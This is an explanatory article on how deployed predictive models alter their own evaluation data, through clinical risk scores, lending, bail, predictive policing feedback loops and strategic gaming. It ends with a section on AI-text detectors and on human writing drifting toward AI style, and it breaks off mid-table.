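Suppose the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. The tool predicts 50% for one group, the staff treat the group, and the new records show that 25% deteriorated. A tool retrained on these records predicts 25% and no longer flags the group. Treatment stops, half of the group deteriorate, and the next version flags them again.

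Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term "naive updating" for replacing a risk model with one fitted to data collected while doctors were acting on the original model's score. The original model estimates the risk for patients with given features when no score is in use. Its replacement estimates their risk while doctors are acting on the original score, so it is wrong as soon as the hospital removes that score. The researchers compare this to influenza, where vaccination makes the disease rarer and someone reading the new figures naively could conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary.

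The error can also affect what a model learns about causes of illness. In another of their examples, a score identifies a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If developers then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, many patients recorded as taking the drug have stopped, so the drug looks safer than it is.

Liley and colleagues analyse repeated naive updates under simplifying assumptions, including that doctors always intervene more when the predicted risk is higher. As with the bank's retraining, the predictions settle if the response is weak enough. If the response is too strong, they eventually alternate between two values. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse results in use, so a hospital might reject the better method.

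Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating the use of models in intensive care with data from 130,000 admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises their three scenarios:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
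| A hospital uses a model of acute kidney injury, then develops a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, the mortality model's developers had not deployed an earlier version, but treatment prompted by the kidney model had altered their training data. A hospital that checks only whether a new model has an earlier version could therefore miss the problem. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions.

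Their results come from simulated responses to the models, but health services do face the problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* presents a score for nationwide use in Scotland, based on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. Scotland had deployed earlier scores for the same purpose. If doctors used any of them to prevent admissions during those years, the new score was trained on outcomes that the earlier scores had changed. The paper discusses how to update such scores safely.

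### Why untreated patients are a misleading sample

Evaluating the tool only on patients who received no extra treatment avoids altered outcomes, but it understates the tool's precision if staff treat the sickest patients. In the hospital example, suppose the staff treat the sickest 60 of the 100 flagged patients, 42 of whom would have deteriorated without treatment. Of the 40 left untreated, 8 deteriorate, so the precision among untreated patients is 20%. The true precision is 50%, because 50 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

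If the staff come to trust the tool more, they might treat 80 of the flagged patients, including 48 who would have deteriorated without treatment. Only 2 of the remaining 20 then deteriorate, so the measured precision halves to 10%, although neither the tool nor the patients have changed.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, identify two conditions under which data from untreated patients can still be used to detect a change in performance. The first is that treated patients would have fared the same without treatment as untreated patients with the same predicted risk. This holds if only the prediction and chance determine whom doctors treat. The second is that the bias from using only untreated patients stays constant. If precision measured in these patients is always 30 percentage points too low, a fall from 20% to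 10% means that true precision has fallen from 50% to 40%.

Growing trust breaks the second condition, as in the example, where the bias increases from 30 points to 40. This could easily happen in practice. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS in which clinicians' use of the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them.

Even when one of the conditions holds, the evaluator has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, because an overall error rate or AUC would change whenever doctors changed the mix of patients they left untreated. The researchers applied their method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method detected that the model lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they continually retrained stayed well calibrated.

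The approach fails completely if every flagged patient receives treatment. The untreated group then consists of the 900 unflagged patients, 18 of whom deteriorate. The tool appears to have a sensitivity of zero, and the evaluator cannot calculate its precision. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that hospitals often use fixed rules like this. For example, a hospital may offer extra support to all patients who score above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. Giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones does not help, because no untreated patient has a score above 10.

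Chen and colleagues distinguish outcome bias, which arises when evaluators include patients whose outcomes were changed by treatment, from selection bias, which arises when evaluators exclude those patients and so don't see their outcomes.

### Loans, bail and biopsies

Lenders cannot observe every outcome, because outcomes are available only for cases in which someone made a particular decision, such as approving a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

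Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank's model flags 300 as risky, and the bank rejects all 300. Of the 700 it accepts, 35 default. The bank knows that 95% of unflagged applicants repay, but it does not know the model's precision, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to about 90%, if all of them would have.

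The bank would also miss changes among the applicants it rejected. If 90 of them would have defaulted, the model's precision is 30% and its sensitivity is 72%. If a recession raised that number to 180 and left the safer applicants unaffected, precision would rise to 60% and sensitivity to 84%, but the bank's records would be the same.

Bail decisions hide the outcomes of defendants who stay in jail. If a court's database lists these defendants as having missed no hearings, an evaluator may count every detained high scorer as a false positive. Excluding detained defendants creates another bias if judges release the most reliable people at each score. The released high scorers then make the score look less precise than it is, as the untreated patients did for the hospital's tool.

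In medicine, the same problem arises when doctors order biopsies mainly for people with a positive screening test. According to Feng and colleagues (2023), statisticians have studied this problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. The biopsy does not change whether someone already has cancer, but cancers that the test misses may never be recorded, which makes the test's sensitivity look too high. If treatment had changed the outcomes instead, as in the hospital example, sensitivity would have looked too low.

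### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing systems estimate where crime will occur so that police can decide where to patrol. The police then record the crimes they discover in the places they visit, and those records become data for the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyse this feedback with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

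One officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one each day. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its share of the crime.

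If both areas have the same crime rate, the correct split is equal, but the urn does not reliably reach it. The share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually makes almost all visits to the area with the higher rate. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. When half the balls are black, the officer visits both areas equally often, and 52.4% of new balls are black on average. This raises the share of black balls, so the officer visits B more often. At 60% black, 62.3% of new balls are black, and at 90% black, 90.8% are. The share of black balls therefore keeps drifting upwards, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches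 100%.

By then, nearly every newly recorded crime is in the area that the system predicted. The amount of crime in each area stays the same throughout the model, but the crimes in A, which make up 48% of the total, go unseen. An evaluator who checked the predictions against those records would therefore find almost perfect sensitivity.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the system gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, and both reflect the true rates, A receives 46.4% of patrols in this example instead of the correct 47.6%. The error grows when the areas' crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 30%, A should receive 25% of patrols but gets about 18%.

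The researchers tested the model on more realistic figures, using drug crime data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents, and another area, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of drug use based on public health data were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first area. When the urn was updated only with discovered crimes, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

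The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that police discover, and a larger share of them where police patrol more often. Suppose areas A and B have the same crime rate of 10%, but A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols and B receives the other 100. The police discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the system ignores each crime in A with a probability of 90% and each crime in B with a probability of 10%, it keeps about nine from each area and correctly treats them as equal. Reported crimes don't need this filter because they don't depend on where the police go.

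Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial system based on the assumption that each recorded crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected system's patrol shares varied widely and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that level.

The correction removes only the bias that comes from where police go. If officers find twice as many crimes per visit in A because they search harder there, the filtered records will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not reflect the true rates, and they cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

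The correction also depends on every area getting some patrols. The simulations chose areas at random, favoring those with higher predictions, but PredPol usually sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions. An area that is never patrolled has no discovered crimes to reweight, just as a hospital that treats everyone above a risk threshold has no untreated patients above it.

In the urn model, patrols discover crimes but don't prevent any. If the officer's presence deters crime in B, the records from B show only the crime that remains, while crimes in A go unseen. Even after correcting for the number of patrols, the records would underestimate how much crime B would have without them.

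## People who change their behaviour to be classified differently

The patients and borrowers in the last two sections could alter a model's statistics without knowing it existed. People who know about a classifier may change their behaviour before it classifies them. Loan applicants pay down a credit card before applying, companies rewrite their websites to rank higher in search results, and writers drop words that readers associate with AI. This is called strategic adaptation, and it is possible only when people can still change the behaviour being classified. As *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out, people can respond to a rule about tax compliance or benefit eligibility, but they cannot change a past conviction or a medical diagnosis.

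### A game with two moves

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues described this situation as a game. The institution moves first by publishing a rule. Each person then decides whether to change their features, which costs money, time or effort. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, write the second move as a choice of new features *z* that maximises

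β*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*)

where *x* stands for the person's original features, *f*(*z*) is 1 if the rule approves someone with features *z* and 0 if it does not, β is the value of approval, and *c*(*x*, *z*) is the cost of the change. The result is a particular kind of distribution map, one that explains why people move and therefore predicts how far.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. Approval is worth 40 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 5. Nobody will spend more than 40, so nobody will raise their score by more than 8 points. Applicants who start between 52 and 59 raise their scores to exactly 60, and everyone else's score stays the same. Everyone who started at 52 or above therefore gets a loan. (An applicant at 52 spends exactly what approval is worth, and the model assumes that such people go ahead.) If the score combines several features, people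 change whichever one raises it at the lowest cost per point, and the 5 refers to that cost.

A bank that expects this can raise the mark to 68. Only applicants who start at 60 or above can reach it, so the bank makes the same decisions as if it had kept the mark at 60 and nobody had responded. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that such a correction works for any rule that adds up weighted features, provided that changing a feature is equally hard for everyone and the difficulty rises in proportion to the size of the change.

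Raising the mark, however, moves the cost from applicants the bank did not want to approve to applicants it did. Someone who starts at 60 qualified under the original rule, but now has to spend 40 to get a loan worth 40. Researchers call the cost that qualified people must pay to be approved the social burden. If there are 100 applicants at each whole-number score, the 800 who start between 60 and 67 spend 18,000 in total. With the mark at 60, the 800 who start between 52 and 59 would have spent the same amount.

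### Gaming and improvement

Whether the bank should keep out the applicants who start below 60 depends on whether they gained their extra points by gaming or by improvement. Gaming changes a person's features, X, but not the outcome, Y. An applicant might borrow from a relative for a month to make their savings look larger. Improvement changes both, as when an applicant finds a better-paid job and can then afford the repayments.

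To see how each affects the bank's statistics, suppose its old records show that 70% of people with a score of 60 repay, and this share rises by two percentage points with each additional point. The highest score is 74, and there are again 100 applicants at each score.

| | Approved | Approved who repay | Repayment at exactly the mark | Old records for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 60, nobody responds | 1,500 | 1,260 (84%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70% |
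| Mark 60, gaming | 2,300 | 1,748 (76%) | 558 of 900 (62%) | 70% |
| Mark 60, improvement | 2,300 | 1,820 (79%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 70% |
| Mark 68, gaming | 1,500 | 1,260 (84%) | 702 of 900 (78%) | 86% |

Gaming lowers the repayment rate at a score of 60 from 70% to 62%, because most people with that score now have the finances of people who used to score lower. This is concept shift, and the rule caused it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the same point when it contrasts manipulation with covariate shift. An evaluator who did not know that applicants were responding to the rule would see that the model was no longer calibrated.

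When applicants actually improve, those who score 60 are as likely to repay as before. Only the mix of scores changes, which is covariate shift, and 72 more people can repay than under gaming. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, still falls from 84% to 79%, because the bank now approves many more people who barely qualify. A drop in precision therefore does not show that anyone has gamed the rule.

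Raising the mark to 68 brings precision back to 84%, but only 78% of people with a score of exactly 68 repay, compared with 86% in the old records. If the evaluator checked calibration, the score would look faulty even though the rule was approving exactly the right people.

Telling gaming from improvement is a causal question, because it depends on whether changing a feature also changes the outcome it is used to predict. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give the example of a bank that uses income and education to predict repayment. Income may help people repay, but education may predict repayment only because social background affects both education and repayment, in which case an applicant who takes a course to get a loan will be no better at repaying it. An audit of the application would find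 nothing wrong, because the applicant did take the course. Góis and colleagues cite Miller and others (2020), who showed that an institution has to learn which features are causes if it wants to encourage improvement.

A bank could use only the causes, but it would lose whatever information education provides about applicants who have not responded to the rule. Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based only on causes can classify everyone correctly after people adapt. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that everyone whose outcome is in doubt is willing to change enough to put it beyond doubt.

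If the bank measures Y later by waiting to see who repays, a repayment rate of 62% among people who scored 60 suggests gaming, and 70% suggests improvement. But perhaps only some of the people below the mark would respond, and they might be the most determined or best organised, who were always more likely to repay than others with the same score. Their repayment rate could then be 70% even if none of them had improved. To rule this out, the bank could tell a random half of future applicants about the rule and compare the ability to repay in the two halves, including people it would normally reject. Improvement would raise the share of the informed half who could repay, whereas gaming would only change who got a loan.

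If people can improve, the bank should raise the mark less. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, for a single score, the most accurate mark is then between the one set by ignoring people's responses and the one set by treating every response as gaming.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from 1997, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Strathern.

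The familiar version is too strong for the bank example. If applicants improve, the score predicts repayment as well as before. If they game it and all face the same costs, the bank can still make the same decisions by raising the mark. In the formal model, only applicants who start within 8 points of the mark change anything, and if approval were worth 10 instead of 40, only those within 2 points would.

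Neither Goodhart's law nor Lucas's critique estimates how much people will change their behaviour. The game-theoretic model can, but only if somebody has measured how much people value approval and how much money or effort it takes them to adapt.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

Colombia has used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who is eligible for social programmes. Households that score below a cut-off qualify. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that after local officials had obtained the scoring formula, unusually many households scored just below the cut-off and unusually few scored just above it. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

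The game predicts this bunching. In the bank example, 900 people score exactly 60, compared with the 100 expected from the old records, and nobody scores between 52 and 59. Real scores are less tidy, but an evaluator can still estimate how many people moved, though not which ones, by comparing the observed distribution with a smooth curve or with the distribution before the formula became known.

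Camacho and Conover mention anecdotal reports that families hid assets or lent each other children for the interview. Hiding a television does not make a family poorer, so this would be gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite research which found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

The timing in Colombia suggests that officials were involved too. An official can write down a lower score without the family doing anything, so the person who adapts to a rule may not be the person it classifies. In the data, this would be hard to distinguish from a family hiding its possessions.

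### An experiment with phones in Kenya

In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through apps that assess applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app to measure how people respond to being assessed this way. Financial regulations prevented them from lending, so the app paid people according to characteristics it predicted, such as income or intelligence.

In an experiment in Nairobi, 1,557 adults with smartphones completed a survey and let an app record their calls, texts and other activity. Each week, the app randomly assigned participants to different payments. In control weeks, they received a fixed amount. In other weeks, they earned money for one specific behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it. In the final phase, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as,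 for example, having a high income. Some participants saw the exact formula, while others were told only what it was meant to predict.

A given payment per action changes the number of texts people send about 14 times as much as the number of calls they make, according to estimates in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the latest version of the study. Incoming calls are about twice as hard to change as outgoing ones, presumably because they require someone else's help.

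The researchers compared two kinds of rule. The standard rule used whatever best predicted each characteristic in the control weeks. For income, it rewarded outgoing calls and deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule allowed for the expected manipulation, and deducted only about 0.1 cents per text because texts were easy to change. The table shows the typical difference (the root mean squared error) between what each rule paid and what it should have paid given people's true characteristics.

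| All predicted characteristics | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Participants had reported their income beforehand, and sending fewer texts could not change it, so the additional error was due to gaming. Someone who saw this increase without knowing about the disclosure could easily conclude that the model had decayed. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimates that disclosure worsened the robust rule's performance by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the size of its advantage over the standard rule is uncertain.

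The rules predicted income poorly to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average weekly payment of around $3. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how disclosure affects a rule than of how well phone use predicts income. Lenders' models may also use features that are harder to change than texting habits.

The changes in individual behaviours were also noisy. The income formula rewarded participants for making more calls and sending fewer texts. When they saw it, they made about 12 more calls a week and sent 16 fewer texts. When they knew only that the app was looking for high earners, they made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, which would have reduced their payments. None of these four changes was statistically significant on its own.

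### People who misjudge the rule

The two-move game assumes that people know the rule and work out the best response to it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested this assumption in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. They asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on applying to college. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed the weight of each part, such as the résumé or the interview, in the score. Participants divided ten hours of preparation among the parts. The first four hours on any part added 5 points per hour, the next four added 2.5 per hour, and any further hours added 1 per hour.

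| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

Most participants in the unequal conditions spent too little time on the most important part. With four parts, the average shortfall was about four hours, and 18 of the 24 participants spent some time on the least important part, where any time was wasted. The task took about five minutes and nobody's college place depended on it, so people might do better with a real application. But they would usually know much less about the rule than participants learned from this chart.

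Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can lose when people are bad at gaming its classifier, because qualified people misjudge the rule too. Some do not try because they believe they already pass or never could, and others try but do too little to pass.

Lv and colleagues call one such failure over-defence, in which an institution protects itself against manipulation that does not happen. If the bank raises its mark to 68 and only half of the 800 applicants between 60 and 67 try to raise their scores, it turns away 400 people it wanted to approve. If those who try are a random half, the share of approved applicants who repay rises from 84% to 87%, so the rule would look better if judged by precision.

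The opposite failure is under-defence, in which people change their features more than the institution expected. Someone who fears rejection might exaggerate far more than the rule requires. Lv and colleagues build loss aversion, personal reference points and distorted probabilities into the game and show how to train a classifier that allows for them. They tested it on synthetic and existing datasets, with responses that followed their own model, so their results do not show how common either failure is among real people.

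### Retraining and secrecy

Many institutions keep the rule secret and retrain it when its performance falls, rather than trying to predict how people will respond. The 2025 version of the Kenyan study simulates how this can go wrong. In the simulation, an institution predicts an outcome from three behaviours, and the most informative one is also the easiest to change.

| Rule | Average squared error on its training data | Average squared error in use |
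|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies on the most informative behaviour, so people change it. The retrained rule gives that behaviour almost no weight, so people stop changing it and change the others instead. The behaviour then looks informative again, and the next rule relies on it again. After a thousand rounds, the rules are still alternating. Each does well on the data used to train it, so an institution that tested only on those data would approve every one. Björkegren and colleagues chose the figures to make manipulation very damaging. They note that retraining on data from all earlier rounds can dampen the swings, although it may take several rounds and settle on a worse rule than the robust one.

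*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a longer contest, in which many lenders choose between lenient, moderate and strict pass marks. Unqualified applicants can fake a better application with little effort or improve with more, while qualified applicants decide whether to put effort into a stronger application. Both sides gradually adopt whatever has been working. Lenders tend to become strict, which places a heavy social burden on qualified applicants.

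Retraining faster can lead to a state in which most unqualified applicants fake. Better detection of faking helps, and so does telling rejected applicants what they could do to qualify. But when strict lenders offer such advice, the model can enter a cycle in which applicants improve, lenders relax, faking returns and lenders become strict again. The model is mathematical and uses no data on real borrowers, but it suggests that a lender's error rate could rise and fall for years with no outside cause.

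Secrecy can prevent some of this, since people find it hard to game a rule they cannot see. In the Kenyan experiment, the standard rule had an error of $4.00 when it was secret, and the robust rule had an error of $4.31, or 8% more, when everyone could see it. Björkegren and colleagues treat this difference as an upper limit on how much accuracy a lender would lose by disclosing its rule in their setting, because in practice people would also manipulate a secret rule to some extent.

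People do discover secret rules. In one case they cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and it prevents applicants who would be willing to improve from finding out how. When a rule is published, an evaluator at least knows the date from which to look for changes in behaviour. People may discover a secret rule at different times, which would make their responses harder to distinguish from ordinary drift in the population.

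### When adapting costs some people less

Raising the bank's mark from 60 to 68 restored the original group of borrowers because every applicant paid the same 5 per point. In practice, some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. In the Kenyan study, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th.

In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) analyses the consequences of such behaviour using the example of a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit record. The agency wants to admit everyone who would benefit and nobody who would be harmed. Applicants can improve their records, for instance by becoming authorised users of someone else's credit card, without necessarily changing how much the programme would help them. The agency can therefore admit people whom the programme harms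 and miss people whom it would have helped. Bong proves that a single higher cut-off eliminates both mistakes if gaming is equally difficult for everyone. If it is more difficult for some groups than for others, no single cut-off can fully correct for the gaming in every group.

The bank would face the same problem if, at each score, half of its applicants (group A) paid 5 to raise their score by one point and the other half (group B) paid 10. Members of A could then raise their scores by up to 8 points, and members of B by up to 4.

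| Mark | Lowest starting score approved in A | Lowest starting score approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 56 | 60 |
| 66 | 58 | 62 |
| 68 | 60 | 64 |

A mark of 68 keeps out everyone who started below 60, but also excludes the members of B who started between 60 and 63. A mark of 64 is right for B but too low for A. A mark of 66 makes the two errors equal in points, but Bong shows that this may not minimise the loss of the worse-affected group. That loss depends on how many people are in the affected range and how much the programme would have helped or harmed them. Separate cut-offs would solve the problem in theory, but the agency would have to know each group's costs and openly hold the groups to different standards.

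A score can also look biased when one group can raise its scores more easily than another. With the pass mark at 68, the people in group A who score exactly 68 started anywhere from 60 to 68, and 78% of them repay. Those in group B started between 64 and 68, and 82% of them repay. An evaluator who compared the groups would find that the score overrates A relative to B, even though the same score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups before the bank published its rule.

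## How widespread AI use changes the texts that detectors and employers judge

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Developers train some detectors on examples of human and machine writing. Others, called zero-shot detectors, use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because machine writing tends to be more predictable. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI has written a growing share of the texts that detectors judge. People have also picked up some of AI's vocabulary, and many who use AI have learned to avoid the words that reveal it.

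### More texts written by AI

University admissions show how quickly the base rate can rise. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only essays it classed as AI-written with high confidence. In the 2020 to 2022 cycles, it flagged almost no applicants. ChatGPT came out the day before the 2022 deadline, so nearly any flag in those years would have been an error, and the detector's false positive rate must have been very low. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited the use of AI.

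The base rate depends on whether the university counts applicants or essays. In 2023 and 2024, applicants who submitted any AI-written essays submitted 2.3 of them on average. If that was still true in 2025, AI wrote only about a quarter of all essays. The false positive rate is also higher per applicant than per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who writes all five essays unaided has about a 5% chance of being flagged at least once.

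The table shows how a rising base rate and changes in writing style affect a detector that sorts 10,000 texts. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Invented figures | AI-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 5% of texts | 475 of 500 (95%) | 95 of 9,500 (1%) | 83% |
| AI writes half of them | 4,750 of 5,000 (95%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 99% |
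| People write more like AI | 4,750 of 5,000 (95%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 96% |
| AI users avoid telltale words | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 94% |

Label shift raises precision from 83% to 99%, but the detector is no better than before. When human style drifts towards AI's, precision is still 96%, but someone who writes without AI is four times as likely to be falsely accused. In the last row, the detector is worse at recognising both kinds of text than in the first, yet its precision is 11 points higher.

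### What the best detectors can do

Some current detectors make far fewer errors than this example assumes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model asked to judge each text, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At these rates, precision would exceed 99% even if AI wrote only 5% of texts. Most of the 12 authors work at universities, but one works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind.

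Detectors can do much worse in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests several on Kazakh. One widely available detector flagged 81% of human-written passages and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. Zero-shot detectors, with thresholds set using human-written Kazakh, wrongly flagged about 1% of human passages but missed much of the machine text.

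### People who talk like AI

To find out whether people have started to sound like AI, researchers need words that people produced without AI. Nobody can be sure who wrote a recent text, so *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) uses unscripted podcasts. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did the same on a larger scale in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, with 824,634 podcast episodes that they screened for spontaneous speech.

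They compared the use of "delve", a word early versions of ChatGPT strongly favoured, with a synthetic control. The control is a weighted mix of other words that together followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release, so it indicates how common "delve" might have been without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control. In sports podcasts, it was slightly below. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

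An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused this. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Later, when they described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Yakura and colleagues did not test detectors, so it is unclear whether this drift has caused any false accusations. A few extra uses of "delve" may have little effect on a detector that weighs many features of a text.

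### Words that writers learned to avoid

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified several words as typical of ChatGPT, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing". The use of these words and of "delve" began to fall almost at once. The use of "significant", which Geng and Trotta had identified at about the same time in a less widely cited paper, continued to rise. They suggest that many authors still use AI but remove the words that might expose them, and that "significant" is too common to arouse suspicion.

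Another explanation is that newer models use the marked words less. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. The podcasts are some evidence of deliberate avoidance. If speakers were only hearing "delve" less often from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level. Instead, in a sample covering all topics, it fell to 35% below the control, with a wide margin of error (7% to 57% below).

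Like the disclosed scoring formulas in the previous section, a published list of AI words shows people what to change. A detector that relied on such a list would gradually miss more AI-written text. It would also stop flagging people who had always used "delve" but dropped it to avoid suspicion, so its false positive rate might fall.

Avoiding a few words may not fool a detector that uses other features, but specialised software can. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 published abstracts in several ways. Pangram 3.2, an earlier version of the detector, flagged more than 80% of the rewrites, and GPTZero flagged about 60%. After the researchers ran the rewrites through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, each detector flagged 4% or less.

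### Longer words in scientific papers

Other changes in writing have persisted. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) used an interrupted time series to test whether trends in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints changed slope after November 2022. "Delve" and "insight" rose and then receded, but the use of "across" kept growing and words kept getting longer. In papers on artificial intelligence, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, began to rise about half a grade per year faster than before, mostly because of longer words. In medical papers, the change was about a third as large.

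Hubarava and Ineichen caution that this timing does not prove that AI caused the changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, based on the full text of 14,262 papers from a major conference on human-computer interaction, dating back to 1982. Words were already getting longer before authors could have used ChatGPT, so the researchers think AI accelerated an existing trend. Vocabulary also became more varied, although many people expect AI to make writing more uniform.

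Research papers on language processing provide more direct evidence of AI's influence. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 37,760 papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found formal words such as "utilize" replacing plain ones such as "use". When they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, it made some of the same changes.

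Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero tended to give higher AI scores to texts with more long and academic words. If people who write without AI adopt this style, their texts may look more like AI writing to detectors. But the researchers pooled original and AI-rewritten texts, so the pattern may partly reflect AI's tendency to use such words.

### Can anyone tell which recent texts are human?

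The obvious way to look for such an effect is to run the same detector on older and newer human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, did this with 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, mostly academic manuscripts and admissions essays, from a professional editing service. Of these, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022 and 30,637 from 2023 to 2025. The researchers ran the unedited and edited versions of each document through 13 publicly available detectors. They treated all the documents as human-written and so counted every flag as a false positive.

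Four of the detectors flagged almost everything and three flagged almost nothing. The table shows the other six.

| Share of documents flagged | Unedited, 2018–2022 | Edited, 2018–2022 | Unedited, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.6% |
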